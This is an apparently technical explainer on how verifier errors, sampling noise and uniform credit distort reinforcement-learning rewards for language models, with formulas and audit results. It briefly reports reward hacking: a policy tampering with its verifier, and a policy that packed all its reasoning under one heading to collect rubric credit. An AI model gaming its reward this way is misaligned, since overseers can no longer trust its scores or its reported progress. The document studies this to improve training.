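# Reward noise in reinforcement learning of language models, and why it hides which steps matter

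## How outcome rewards train a language model, and where noise enters

Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods in which a system tries something, receives a score for the result, and changes so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, apply it late in training. By then the model has learned from a huge body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) and can already write fluent answers. Reinforcement learning then pushes it toward correct or working answers, such as calculations that reach the right number or programs that run. It can also train the model to use tools such as a search engine or a command line.

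The model usually receives a score only after it has worked through a whole problem. A program checks the final result and gives the entire attempt one number, the outcome reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for this late stage of training, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for the case where a simple verification function supplies that number. Developers had previously used a reward model, a second neural network trained on human preferences. The Chinese company DeepSeek then made RLVR famous with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company rewarded a model for correct final answers and a fixed output format, and did not constrain the content of its reasoning. During training, the model's score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

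The method works well, but a single number for a whole attempt carries very little information about what happened during it, and that number can be wrong.

### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible next token or action. A rollout is one complete attempt by the policy at a task, from prompt to final answer. The verifier is the program or model that decides whether the result is correct. For math, it typically extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key, and for code, it runs the program against tests.

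*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks one cycle of training into four operations. The policy writes a group of independent rollouts for the same prompt. The verifier gives each a reward, usually 1 or 0. The training algorithm turns the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than expected. Finally, the algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. DeepSeek's run lasted 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question, or 512 rollouts per step.

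The update rests on an older idea, the policy gradient. The aim is to raise the average reward over everything the policy might write, and nobody can list everything it might write. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, go through the standard way out. A piece of calculus turns the slope of that average into something a computer can estimate from a handful of sampled rollouts:

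$$g=\mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is a rollout of $T$ tokens, $R(\tau)$ is its reward, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over rollouts. The term $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gave to the token $a_t$ after the preceding text $s_t$. The gradient of its logarithm is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that token more likely. The reward $R(\tau)$ is outside the sum, so it multiplies the gradient for every token the policy wrote by the same amount. Text the policy did not write, such as a tool's output, adds no term to the sum, because changing the parameters does not change how the tool behaves.

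With rewards of 1 and 0, this formula only pushes the probabilities of sampled tokens up, and the model learns nothing directly from failures. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward for that prompt. This doesn't change the average direction of the update, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one, so an equal push on every option cancels out. The baseline does affect how much the update varies from one sample to the next. Reward minus baseline is the simplest form of the advantage.

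Algorithms differ mainly in how they compute the baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard, trains a critic, a second model that predicts the expected reward from a partial rollout. PPO uses these predictions to compute a separate advantage for each token. The critic reduces the variance of the updates, but its prediction errors can bias them, as Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) explain in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*.

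Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without the critic and compares each rollout with its siblings on the same prompt. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

that is, its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the rollout then receives this same $A_i$. Some variants leave out the division; Wei and colleagues describe one, Dr. GRPO. If all the rollouts in a group get the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

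*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) gives a closed form of the formula for rewards of 1 and 0. If a fraction $p$ of the group succeeded, each success gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each failure gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, so each success counts more when successes are rarer. In a group of eight rollouts with two correct, $p$ is 0.25, so each correct rollout gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. These values use a standard deviation computed by dividing by eight, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025); software that divides by seven gives values about 6% smaller in magnitude, with the same signs.

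### Verifier noise

Researchers use "noise" for several different problems with this procedure, and much confusion comes from treating them as one. Verifier noise means errors in the outcome reward itself. Sampling noise is chance variation from judging the policy on few rollouts. Uniform credit means giving every step of a rollout the same share of credit or blame. It is often called noise too, because it obscures the signal for any single step. Only verifier noise is an error in the score, so a perfect verifier would not remove the other two.

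A verifier can accept a wrong result, which is a false positive, or reject a correct one, which is a false negative. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives the example of a false negative from a checker that compares strings of characters and treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. The survey identifies four places where errors enter the loop. The answer key may be wrong or incomplete. The software may extract the answer badly from the surrounding text. The checker, test suite or judging model may be at fault. The policy may have enough access to tamper with the verifier or its surroundings. The rates of false positives and false negatives vary enormously, but rule-based answer checkers tend to produce false negatives and test suites tend to produce false positives.

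The false-positive rate is the share of wrong results that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct results that it rejects. The share of accepted rollouts that are wrong can be far higher than the false-positive rate. Suppose the policy solves a hard prompt one time in twenty, and the verifier has a false-positive rate of 5% and no false negatives. Out of 400 rollouts, it accepts the 20 correct ones and 19 of the 380 wrong ones, so nearly half of the 39 rollouts that training reinforces are wrong.

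Rad and colleagues combine a verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates into one number, J, known in statistics as Youden's index. J is one minus the sum of the two rates. A perfect verifier has J = 1, while a coin toss or a verifier that accepts everything has J = 0. When J is negative, the verifier is more likely to accept a wrong result than a correct one. On average, a correct rollout earns a reward of one minus the false-negative rate and a wrong rollout earns the false-positive rate, so J is the difference between their average rewards. In the simplest models of training, J also determines the speed and direction of learning.

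J is the same for a verifier that wrongly rejects 30% of correct work and one that wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect work. It also does not reflect whether the errors follow a pattern. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), an experimental study of verification errors, found that different error patterns led to different training results, which were hard to predict from an overall error rate or from J. A policy can learn to trigger errors that depend on a keyword or a format, but not errors that occur at random.

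Going back to the group of eight, the table gives the advantages when the verifier makes a single mistake.

| Verifier's verdicts | Accepted | Advantage of each accepted rollout | Advantage of each rejected rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| One wrong rollout accepted | 3 of 8 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| One correct rollout rejected | 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

After the false positive, the wrongly accepted rollout's advantage rises from −0.58 to +1.29, so the update reinforces every step in it instead of discouraging them. The other rollouts' advantages also change, because the error shifts the group mean and standard deviation. The two correct rollouts lose a quarter of their advantage, and the five remaining wrong ones are discouraged more strongly. After the false negative, the rejected correct rollout's advantage drops from +1.73 to −0.38, so the update discourages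 all of its steps, while the other correct rollout's advantage rises to +2.65.

The false positive gives a third of the group's positive weight to a rollout that failed. With the false negative, the update still reinforces only correct work, but it loses one good example and leans too heavily on the other. If the verifier had rejected both correct rollouts, all eight rewards would have been zero and the group would have dropped out of the update, wasting computing time but teaching the policy nothing false.

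### Sampling noise

Now suppose the verifier is perfect and the policy's true success rate on some prompt is 25%. A group of eight rollouts will contain exactly two correct ones, the expected number, only about 31% of the time. It will contain one about 27% of the time, three about 21%, and none about 10%. A correct rollout therefore receives an advantage of +2.65 if it is the only correct one in its group, +1.73 if there are two, and +1.29 if there are three. These are the same figures as in the table, but here they arise without verifier error, so nobody could tell from one group's advantages whether verifier error or chance had changed them.

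The group mean is only an estimate of the expected reward. *CoRPO* (2025) puts typical group sizes at 4 to 16 and notes that the mean of so few samples falls below the true expected reward about half the time, which inflates every advantage in the group. Sometimes the error is large enough to reverse an advantage's sign. In *MC-GRPO*, Kim (2026) drew 128 rollouts for each of 250 prompts and used the mean of all 128 to determine the reference sign of each advantage. Kim then recomputed the signs from random subsets of two, four and eight rollouts, and they disagreed with the reference most often in the smallest subsets. Kim also deliberately flipped signs during training and found that accuracy fell steadily as the share of flips grew, by about 4% at a flip rate of 5%.

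These reversals happen only with graded rewards. In Kim's example, the rollout that changes sign has a reward of 0.5. When every reward is exactly 1 or 0, the group mean lies between the two, so no success can have a negative advantage and no failure a positive one. Bad luck in sampling can only distort the size of an advantage or reduce it to zero. With a strict pass-or-fail verifier, then, an advantage with the wrong sign points to a verifier error rather than a small group.

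Small groups still reduce accuracy. Kim trained a small model on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and got 78.90% accuracy with two rollouts per prompt and 84.53% with eight. Part of that gap must come from learning on fewer examples. But accuracy in the two-rollout setting rose to 83.54% when Kim generated one extra rollout and used the group's median as the baseline instead of the mean, which suggests that the noisy baseline caused much of the gap.

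The obvious remedy is to sample more rollouts. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) reports that this gives a steadier baseline and better models up to a point, but training takes longer and the hardware eventually runs out of memory. Wei and colleagues split the expected squared error of an update into squared bias and variance, and only the variance shrinks as the number of rollouts grows. More rollouts therefore don't correct the error from a verifier that always accepts the same kind of wrong answer.

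### Uniform credit

Even with a correct score and a very large sample, the score applies to a whole rollout, not to individual steps. Developers would often like to know the step credit, which is how much one step changed the chance of success. A step might be a line of reasoning, a tool call or a message to another agent. At a few critical steps, the policy's choice strongly changes the chance of success, while at most others almost any reasonable choice would do. *FIPO* (2026), a proposal for finer credit, points out that GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, regardless of what that token contributed.

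If a rollout reasons correctly until an error in its last step, the update suppresses the correct reasoning along with the error. *R³L* (2026) uses this case to motivate its method. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes the reverse order, in which a wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. In both cases the attempt failed, so the verifier's score of zero is accurate.

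Giving every step in a rollout the same credit can work because the policy-gradient formula is right on average. A useful step appears more often in successful rollouts than in failed ones, so over many rollouts it receives more positive than negative credit, while for an irrelevant step the two roughly cancel. Uniform credit mainly adds noise to the update rather than bias, and it takes many rollouts to average that noise out. The number needed depends partly on how many steps share each score, since the noise can grow with the length of the rollout.

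Rollouts have become very long. Zhang puts reasoning rollouts at about 500 tokens for school arithmetic and at 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. DeepSeek capped rollouts at 32,768 tokens in its R1-Zero run and later doubled the cap. Zhang gives DeepSeek-R1's average on the 2025 AIME as 23,000 tokens. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, so training on a rollout of that length spreads at most one bit over 23,000 choices.

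Agents, models that act in many turns and see the result of each action before choosing the next, typically run for 10 to more than 100 turns by Zhang's account. Measured runs bear this out:

- The 32,370 completed runs in *Interlock* (2026) averaged 27.6 turns, 42 tool calls and about 84,000 tokens, and one run in twenty went beyond 51 turns.
- On SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) recorded medians of about 40 turns for a smaller model and just over 70 for a larger one. The larger model's median rose to 108 when the researchers took away its planning step.
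- One of the longest runs in *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), where a simulated user keeps asking for changes, took the agent more than 1,000 steps.

The effect of a verifier error also depends on the length of the rollout. Suppose one of the six wrong rollouts in the group of eight is an agent run of 30 steps, 29 of them sound and one fatal. With a correct verdict, all 30 steps get −0.58, so the update discourages the 29 sound steps too. With a false positive, all 30 get +1.29, so the update reinforces the fatal step too. The false positive therefore gives more steps the right sign, 29 instead of one. Neither verdict separates the fatal step from the others. Only comparison with other rollouts could do that, but the group has just seven others, and most of them probably went wrong somewhere else.

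## What theory says about noise and the credit of a single step

Comparing enough rollouts can distinguish a fatal step from a sound one. The number needed depends on how often the verifier errs and how much of the task remains after the step. Short calculations can estimate both effects. The simplest ones treat verifier errors as random, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on whether the rollout's result is correct.

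### Random errors shrink every gap

Take a step after which the policy goes on to succeed with probability $s$. Let $f_+$ be the verifier's false-positive rate and $f_-$ its false-negative rate. Since successes earn $1-f_-$ on average and failures $f_+$, the average reward after this step is

$$s(1-f_-)+(1-s)f_+=f_++Js,\qquad J=1-f_+-f_-$$

The term $f_+$ is the same for every step, so it cancels in any comparison between two steps, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group mean. This leaves the true chance of success multiplied by $J$.

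Suppose one step leads to success 60% of the time and its alternative 40% of the time. A verifier that flips 20% of its verdicts at random has a J of 0.6. The average rewards become 0.56 and 0.44, so the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.12. As long as J is positive, the better step still has the higher average reward, but the difference is harder to distinguish from chance.

The extra cost is easy to work out. Imagine estimating the worth of each step by sampling continuations, which are fresh attempts from that point to the end of the task. The aim is a standard error no larger than half the gap. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the average rewards after the two steps, the number of continuations per step is

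$$n=\frac{4\left[a_1(1-a_1)+a_2(1-a_2)\right]}{(a_1-a_2)^2}$$

With a perfect verifier, this comes to 48 continuations per step. The number rises to 137 when the verifier flips 20% of its verdicts and to 1,248 when it flips 40%. These figures come from the formulas above, not from an experiment. The number of continuations grows roughly as one over J squared, so halving J roughly quadruples it.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and noise changes that too. Rad and colleagues show that the average advantage of a correct rollout exceeds that of a wrong one by

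$$\frac{J}{\sigma},\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{a(1-a)}$$

where $a$ is the share of rollouts that the verifier accepts. For a prompt that the policy solves 25% of the time, a perfect verifier gives a gap of 2.31, the distance between +1.73 and −0.58 in the earlier group of eight. With 20% random flips the gap falls to 1.26. That is a drop of 46%, although J fell by only 40%, because the flips also raised the standard deviation.

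On hard prompts, the change in standard deviation can matter more than the change in J. If the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time and the verifier has 5% false positives and no false negatives, J is still 0.95, but the gap shrinks by 30%, from 4.59 to 3.20.

The same formula implies that, at equal J, false positives slow learning more on hard prompts and false negatives slow it more on easy ones. A verifier that wrongly rejects 70% of correct results and one that wrongly accepts 70% of wrong ones both have a J of 0.3 if they make no other errors. At a success rate of 13%, the first gives a gap of 1.55 and the second 0.68. Above 50%, the second gives the larger gap. This fits the coding runs of Rad and colleagues, in which a model that began at about 13% accuracy learned more from the verifier that made only false negatives.

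### Slower learning or a worse end point

Rad and colleagues go on to ask what the shrunken gap does over a whole training run. Let $w$ be the probability that the policy answers a given prompt wrongly. In their simplest model, with small updates and no sampling noise, it changes over time as

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything on the right other than J has a fixed sign, so J decides the direction:

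- If J is above zero, wrong answers become rarer until they vanish.
- If J is zero, there is no systematic change, whatever the number of rollouts.
- If J is below zero, training makes wrong answers more common until they take over.

Within the first regime, noise changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. Rad and colleagues sum this up as "rate, not fate" and estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps.

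In the model, learning is slow when $w$ is close to 0 or 1. With a perfect verifier, a prompt that the policy solves 5% of the time improves about twelve times more slowly than one it solves half the time. Because real groups are finite, sampling noise also makes the policy wander around the path the model predicts, by an amount that shrinks with the square root of the group size. Near J = 0, this noise may account for most of the policy's movement.

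The "rate, not fate" result does not hold when the training objective includes a KL penalty, as it does in many recipes. This term penalizes the policy for moving its probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the model at the start of training. The policy then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and Rad and colleagues find that this point depends on J. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that for any positive J below 1, the policy still ends up better than the reference model, but with a strictly lower success rate than it would reach with a perfect verifier, and longer training does not close the difference.

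The size of the difference depends heavily on the penalty. For a prompt that the reference model solves 25% of the time, the formula of El Mansouri and colleagues with a penalty weight of 0.5 gives a final success rate of practically 100% with a perfect verifier and about 82% with 20% random flips. At a penalty weight of 0.1, both rates end above 99.9%. Extra computing time can therefore make up for random errors when the penalty is weak or absent, but not when it is strong.

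### Longer rollouts and noisier gradients

Even with a perfect verifier, the length of a rollout is a problem. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of the thousands of token terms in a rollout's gradient have nothing to do with the reward and only add noise.

Wei and colleagues put an upper limit on this noise. Each token's term averages to zero given the text before it, so the terms of different tokens are uncorrelated and their variances add. If the average squared size of a term is at most $C$ and the reward lies between 0 and 1, the variance of the gradient estimate from one rollout of $H$ steps is at most $CH$.

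What matters for training is the size of this variance relative to the signal. Wei and colleagues define the noise scale $\nu$ as the variance divided by the squared length of the average gradient. If that length never falls below some value $m$, however long the rollouts get, then

$$\nu\le\frac{CH}{m^2}-1$$

so the noise scale grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. A batch of $\nu$ rollouts contains about as much noise as signal, and a longer task may need a proportionally larger batch.

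Wei and colleagues checked the growth in two simulated control tasks, a running robot (HalfCheetah) and a pendulum. Increasing the number of actions per rollout 40-fold, from 5 to 200, raised GRPO's noise scale 28-fold for the robot (from 144 to 4,032) and 41-fold for the pendulum (from 13 to 533). They also approximate how closely an update's direction matches the true one, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for unrelated directions. For the robot and a batch of 512 rollouts, the approximate similarity is 88% of the best attainable value at 5 actions and 34% at 200.

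*Agentic ESOpt* (2026) arrives at roughly linear growth by a separate argument. It compares policy gradients with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the model's parameters instead of assigning credit to actions. The argument measures length by the number of actions the agent actually takes, including failed and useless ones, so an agent that takes many such actions produces noisier updates than the task requires. The argument covers only one contribution to the noise, and rewards may also become rarer as tasks get longer.

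Real rollouts can stay well below the limit, because tokens differ greatly in how much noise they add. Measured at the model's output scores, before conversion to probabilities, the average squared size of a token's term equals one minus the sum of the squared token probabilities. This is 0.5 for an even choice between two tokens, but only about 0.002 when the policy gives one token a probability of 99.9%. Much of a long rollout can consist of such near-certain tokens, so a rollout of 23,000 tokens need not be 46 times as noisy as one of 500.

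The condition that the average gradient doesn't shrink is less certain to hold. It held in the control tasks, where the squared gradient even grew with length, but the reward there was an average over the whole run, so partial progress counted. Many language-model tasks reward only a completely correct result, and success gets rarer as more steps have to go right.

In the formulas of Decugis and colleagues, the signal shrinks as success becomes rare. In Dr. GRPO, the variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the total push from a prompt's successes is proportional to $s(1-s)$, where $s$ is the success rate. It falls from 0.25 at a success rate of 50% to about 0.01 at 1%. With GRPO's division, the push is the square root of this and falls from 0.5 to about 0.1. If the signal keeps shrinking as tasks lengthen, the noise scale can grow much faster than the number of steps.

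### Critical forks

Some of the variance in the reward comes from the choices that training should find, so it isn't only a nuisance. At each point in a rollout, the chance of eventual success may depend on which token the policy picks next. In *The Variance of Thought*, Li (2025) measures the variance of that chance over the policy's possible picks, and calls the point a critical fork if this variance exceeds a chosen threshold.

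If the policy's own choices are the only source of randomness, the variance of the final reward is exactly the sum of these local variances, each averaged over the points that rollouts reach. Tools add a term to the sum, because a search engine or an unreliable program can change the outcome by itself. Separating the two sources requires repeating the same action from the same point many times. Li considers the resources this takes to be the main open problem for agents.

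Local variance depends on how often the policy picks each option as well as on how much the choice matters. For a choice between two options, it is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the probability of the rarer option and $\Delta$ is the difference in success rates. An even choice between certain success and certain failure has a variance of 0.25. If the policy picks the winning option only 1% of the time, the variance drops to about 0.01, although the choice matters just as much. It also takes about 100 samples on average to see the winning option once.

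Li also derives a way to rule out, without rollouts, some points that can't be critical. The local variance is never larger than one minus the sum of the squared token probabilities, the same quantity used above to measure a token's noise. If the policy gives one token a probability of 99%, for example, the local variance is at most about 0.02. A high bound doesn't show that a point is critical, because the policy may split its probability between two paraphrases that lead to the same result.

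### What it costs to judge a correct step

Li studies how the length of a chain of steps affects the credit for a single step. The policy gets each step either right or wrong, and the reward is 1 only if every step is right.

A policy with an even chance of getting each of seven such steps right completes the whole chain once in 128 attempts on average. By Li's formulas, the last step accounts for half of the variance in the reward and the first for less than 1%, although both are equally necessary. Getting the first step right raises the chance of success only from 1/128 to 1/64, because six steps remain, while the last step decides the outcome of the few rollouts that reach it. An early step can therefore look unimportant simply because the policy is still bad at the later ones.

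Now suppose that the policy takes the correct step with probability $p$ and that all later steps succeed with probability $P$. Before the step, the chance of success is $pP$. After the correct step it is $P$, so the advantage of that step is $(1-p)P$. A single rollout returns only a 1 or a 0, with a variance of $P(1-P)$. For the standard error to be as small as the advantage, one needs

$$n=\frac{1-P}{(1-p)^2P}$$

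rollouts that take the correct step, or about $1/((1-p)^2P)$ when $P$ is small. This assumes that the chance of success before the step is already known exactly. At $p=0.5$ and $P=0.01$ the formula gives 396 rollouts. If ten more even choices follow the step, it gives about 4,100, and every further one doubles the cost. A step that the policy already takes 90% of the time costs more still, 9,900 rollouts at $P=0.01$, because taking it is then barely better than average.

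In this model, a wrong step always leads to a reward of zero, so a single rollout gives its exact value. The only difficulty is recognizing that a correct step was correct. Starting new rollouts from the step doesn't avoid this difficulty, because they must also get through every later step. A critic could avoid it by learning to predict the chance of success from nearby points, but only if it can tell very small chances apart.

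Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *H1*, find the same dependence for a whole training update. They also reward only a fully correct chain, and they show that the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to the number of rollouts times the chance of complete success. If each step has a fixed chance of going wrong, the necessary batch size grows exponentially with the number of steps. The gain from a noise-free update also shrinks exponentially, so even a huge batch brings only a small improvement. In their model, training on short chains first and gradually lengthening them reduces the growth in batch size from exponential to linear, because success stays common at every stage.

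This exponential growth doesn't contradict the proportional limit of Wei and colleagues, because they assume that the gradient stays above a minimum size, which it doesn't in an all-or-nothing chain.

Motwani and colleagues also tested how well a simple chain describes a real model. They linked school arithmetic problems so that each answer fed into the next problem. A model with 3 billion parameters solved 82.8% of single problems. If errors were independent, it would have solved 68.5% of the two-problem chains, 56.8% of the three-problem chains and about 39% of the five-problem chains. It actually solved 35.1%, 20.1% and 3.6%.

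Li's formula can account for this because it allows each step its own chance of success. But calculating $P$ from accuracy on isolated steps would, at five problems, underestimate the effort needed to judge an early step by a factor of about ten. In other ways, the chain underestimates the chance of success, because models sometimes go back and correct an earlier error. This also means that a wrong step no longer leads to a reward of zero on every attempt.

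### Verifier errors at the end of a long chain

Neither Li nor Motwani and colleagues include verifier errors in these calculations. The formula for random errors makes it possible to add them. After the correct step, the verifier accepts a share $a=f_++JP$ of the rollouts, and the advantage shrinks to $J(1-p)P$. The number of rollouts becomes

$$n=\frac{a(1-a)}{J^2(1-p)^2P^2}$$

This formula and the figures in the table are derived from the results above. The table shows the number of rollouts at which the standard error equals the advantage, as in Li's formula, for a step with $p=0.5$. This requirement is looser than the one in the earlier example with success rates of 60% and 40%.

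| Chance P that all later steps succeed | Perfect verifier | 5% false negatives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 0.1 | 36 | 38 | 55 |
| 0.01 | 396 | 417 | 2,480 |
| 0.001 | about 4,000 | about 4,200 | about 214,000 |

The two kinds of error have the same J of 0.95 but very different effects. When success is rare, false negatives raise the number of rollouts needed by about 5%, because they only remove some of the successes. False positives raise it far more, because some failures are rewarded too. At $P=0.001$, a thousand rollouts that take the correct step contain about one real success and fifty accepted failures.

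In the formula, the number of rollouts needed now grows as $1/P^2$ instead of $1/P$ when $P$ is small. False positives begin to dominate once their rate is comparable to $P$, so a rate that has little effect on an easy task can greatly increase the rollouts needed on a hard one. With the rate lowered to 0.5%, the formula still gives about 24,000 rollouts at $P=0.001$, six times as many as with a perfect verifier.

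Random verifier errors affect Li's sum of local variances in the same way, multiplying the whole sum by J squared and adding the verifier's own variance. In the chain of seven even choices, with 5% false positives, about 87% of the variance in reward between rollouts would come from verifier errors rather than from any step.

### Errors that are not random

All of this assumes random errors, but real verifiers often make errors that aren't random. For example, errors can cluster on particular prompts. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined 24,998 groups of eight rollouts from a small model on math problems. Verifier errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53, so eight rollouts average out errors only about as well as 1.7 independent ones would. Errors clustered strongly on answers with square roots or symbolic expressions, but hardly at all on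 answers with units. Some of the correlation may reflect differences in difficulty between prompts, which Xin doesn't separate from other causes.

The J formula still holds when errors cluster, but J should be calculated from the error rates on a single prompt, because two steps of the same rollout belong to the same prompt. Suppose that a verifier is perfect on 90% of prompts and no better than a coin toss on the other 10%. Learning is not slowed on the first group, and on the second no number of continuations would reveal the better step. The overall J of 0.9 would wrongly suggest slightly slower learning on every prompt. If a prompt's answer key is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct answer and accepts any wrong one that matches the key, so J for that prompt is zero or negative.

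A more serious departure occurs when the verifier's errors depend on what the policy writes. Suppose that step A leads to a correct result 50% of the time and that the verifier catches every failure. Step B leads to a correct result 40% of the time, but the verifier accepts half of the failures. The average reward is 0.5 after A and 0.7 after B, so training favors the worse step. With equal numbers of rollouts from both steps, the verifier has a false-positive rate of 27% and a J of 0.73. Step credit can therefore have the wrong sign even when J is well above zero, and more rollouts would only increase confidence in the wrong conclusion.

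Gupta and Joshi call the lack of a theory for such errors under GRPO the largest gap in the field. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, supply part of one for a simpler setting. They leave out sampling noise and GRPO's normalization, and they assume a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct response. Under these assumptions, training never lowers the share of responses that the verifier accepts, but there is no limit on how many of those responses are wrong. If acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the wrong share of accepted responses rises from 20% to 40%, the reward improves by ten points but true accuracy falls from 40% to 36%.

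Two factors determine whether the share of accepted errors grows. The first is their current share. Accepted errors contribute to the gradient in proportion to it, so the more there are, the more strongly training reinforces them. The second is how the model generalizes. The changes that make correct responses more likely than rejected ones may favor accepted errors even more, which makes their share grow faster, or may work against them and keep their share down.

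Moya and colleagues then prove that no one can tell from the training record alone which case applies. The record contains the prompts, responses, verdicts and everything computed from them. It would be the same whether all the accepted responses were correct or some were wrong, because correctness affects training only through the verdicts. So no method that relies only on this record can guarantee that it will detect accepted errors, or reduce them without also reducing correct responses. The proof covers guarantees that must hold for every possible pattern of correctness. Someone who knows the subject can often see that a response is wrong, but the record doesn't contain such outside judgments.

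## Audits of reasoning steps: how often the reward mislabels them

Several research groups have asked people or a second language model to judge rollouts step by step. These audits measure how often uniform credit reinforces a wrong step or discourages a correct one. In most of these cases, the verifier judged the final answer correctly.

### An audit of 1,000 solutions

In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 solutions to math problems from Qwen3-8B, an open model, with its long "thinking" mode switched off. The model wrote each step under a numbered heading, and the researchers split the solutions at these headings. A second model judged each step as correct or incorrect. They gave this model the problem, the true answer and the earlier steps, which the researchers told it to assume were correct. The published counts cover 997 of the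 solutions.

| Final answer | Solutions | Correct steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 388 | 1,578 | 350 |
| Wrong | 609 | 1,622 | 1,630 |

In solutions with a correct answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, but an outcome reward reinforces them. Half of these 388 solutions contain at least one wrong step. In solutions with a wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were correct, but the reward discourages them. Overall, the reward gives 38% of steps the opposite sign from the one the judge would give.

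The 49.9% probably overstates how much useful work the reward discourages. If step 3 calculates correctly with a wrong number from step 2, the judge's instructions lead it to accept step 3, even though it brings the solution no closer to the right answer. The judge also accepted every step in 18 of the failed solutions. Correct steps should add up to a correct answer, so it probably missed some errors, though a solution may also have broken off before the end. The steps were also large, about five per solution, and each could hold several calculations, so dividing the solutions into smaller steps would give different percentages.

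Still, long failed rollouts contain a lot of sound work. According to *InT* (2026), more than 60% of the first errors in failed rollouts come after the 50th step. Models can learn from solutions with wrong final answers, and *Shape of Thought* (2025) suggests this is because many of the steps are correct and reusable.

*ACPO* (2026) paired correct and failed solutions to the same competition problems and marked the first real error in each failed one. Up to that point, the policy was about equally certain of its next token in both solutions. After the error, it became less certain in the failed solution and stayed that way. A uniform penalty may therefore fall mostly on the uncertain steps after the error, even though the policy may have made the error itself confidently.

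The table also fits the theory that uniform credit is right on average. A correct step belonged to a successful solution 49% of the time, and a wrong step only 18% of the time. Much of the mislabeling should therefore average out, except for wrong steps that make a correct final answer more likely. These figures mix easy and hard problems, though, and the difference may be smaller in GRPO, which compares rollouts on the same prompt.

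### Training on step scores

Xie and colleagues also tested whether more precise credit improves training. They had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, write a rubric for each problem, a short checklist of steps that a good solution needs, mistakes to avoid and optional insights. During training, a judge model identifies which items apply to a rollout and at which step. The method compares each step's score with the scores of the same-numbered step in the other rollouts on that prompt, and adds the result to the usual advantage.

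The most informative comparison is with Rubrics as Rewards, an earlier method that gives the whole rollout one rubric score, because both methods used the same rubrics and judge. On six math benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 68.96% with whole-rollout scores and 72.53% with step scores. The larger Qwen3-32B averaged 73.06% and 75.81%. Most of the smaller model's gain over plain GRPO, which averaged 58.54%, did not come from scoring steps, since DAPO, an improved variant of GRPO that uses no rubrics, already averaged 67.26%.

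Step scores also gave the policy a new way to exploit the reward. When Xie and colleagues left out the comparison between rollouts, average accuracy fell to 56.76%, not far above the untrained model's 53%. Rubric items that every rollout satisfied still earned a reward, and the policy learned to put all its reasoning under a single heading, which received the credit for all those items. With the comparison, an item that every rollout satisfies at the same step earns nothing.

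Two of the researchers checked 664 of the training judge's decisions. They agreed with it on 89.3% of the decisions about whether an item applied and 80.7% of those about which step it belonged to. So roughly one credit in five may have gone to the wrong step, but training still improved. A much smaller judge, with 4 billion parameters, still gave an average of 71.00%.

### Right answers from flawed reasoning

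In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked only at rollouts with a correct final answer and measured how many contained an invalid step. These flawed successes are not false positives in the sense used so far, because their final answers are correct. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, they made up 20–40% of the correct rollouts from three models. The definition covers any invalid step, so it can include an error that the model later corrects.

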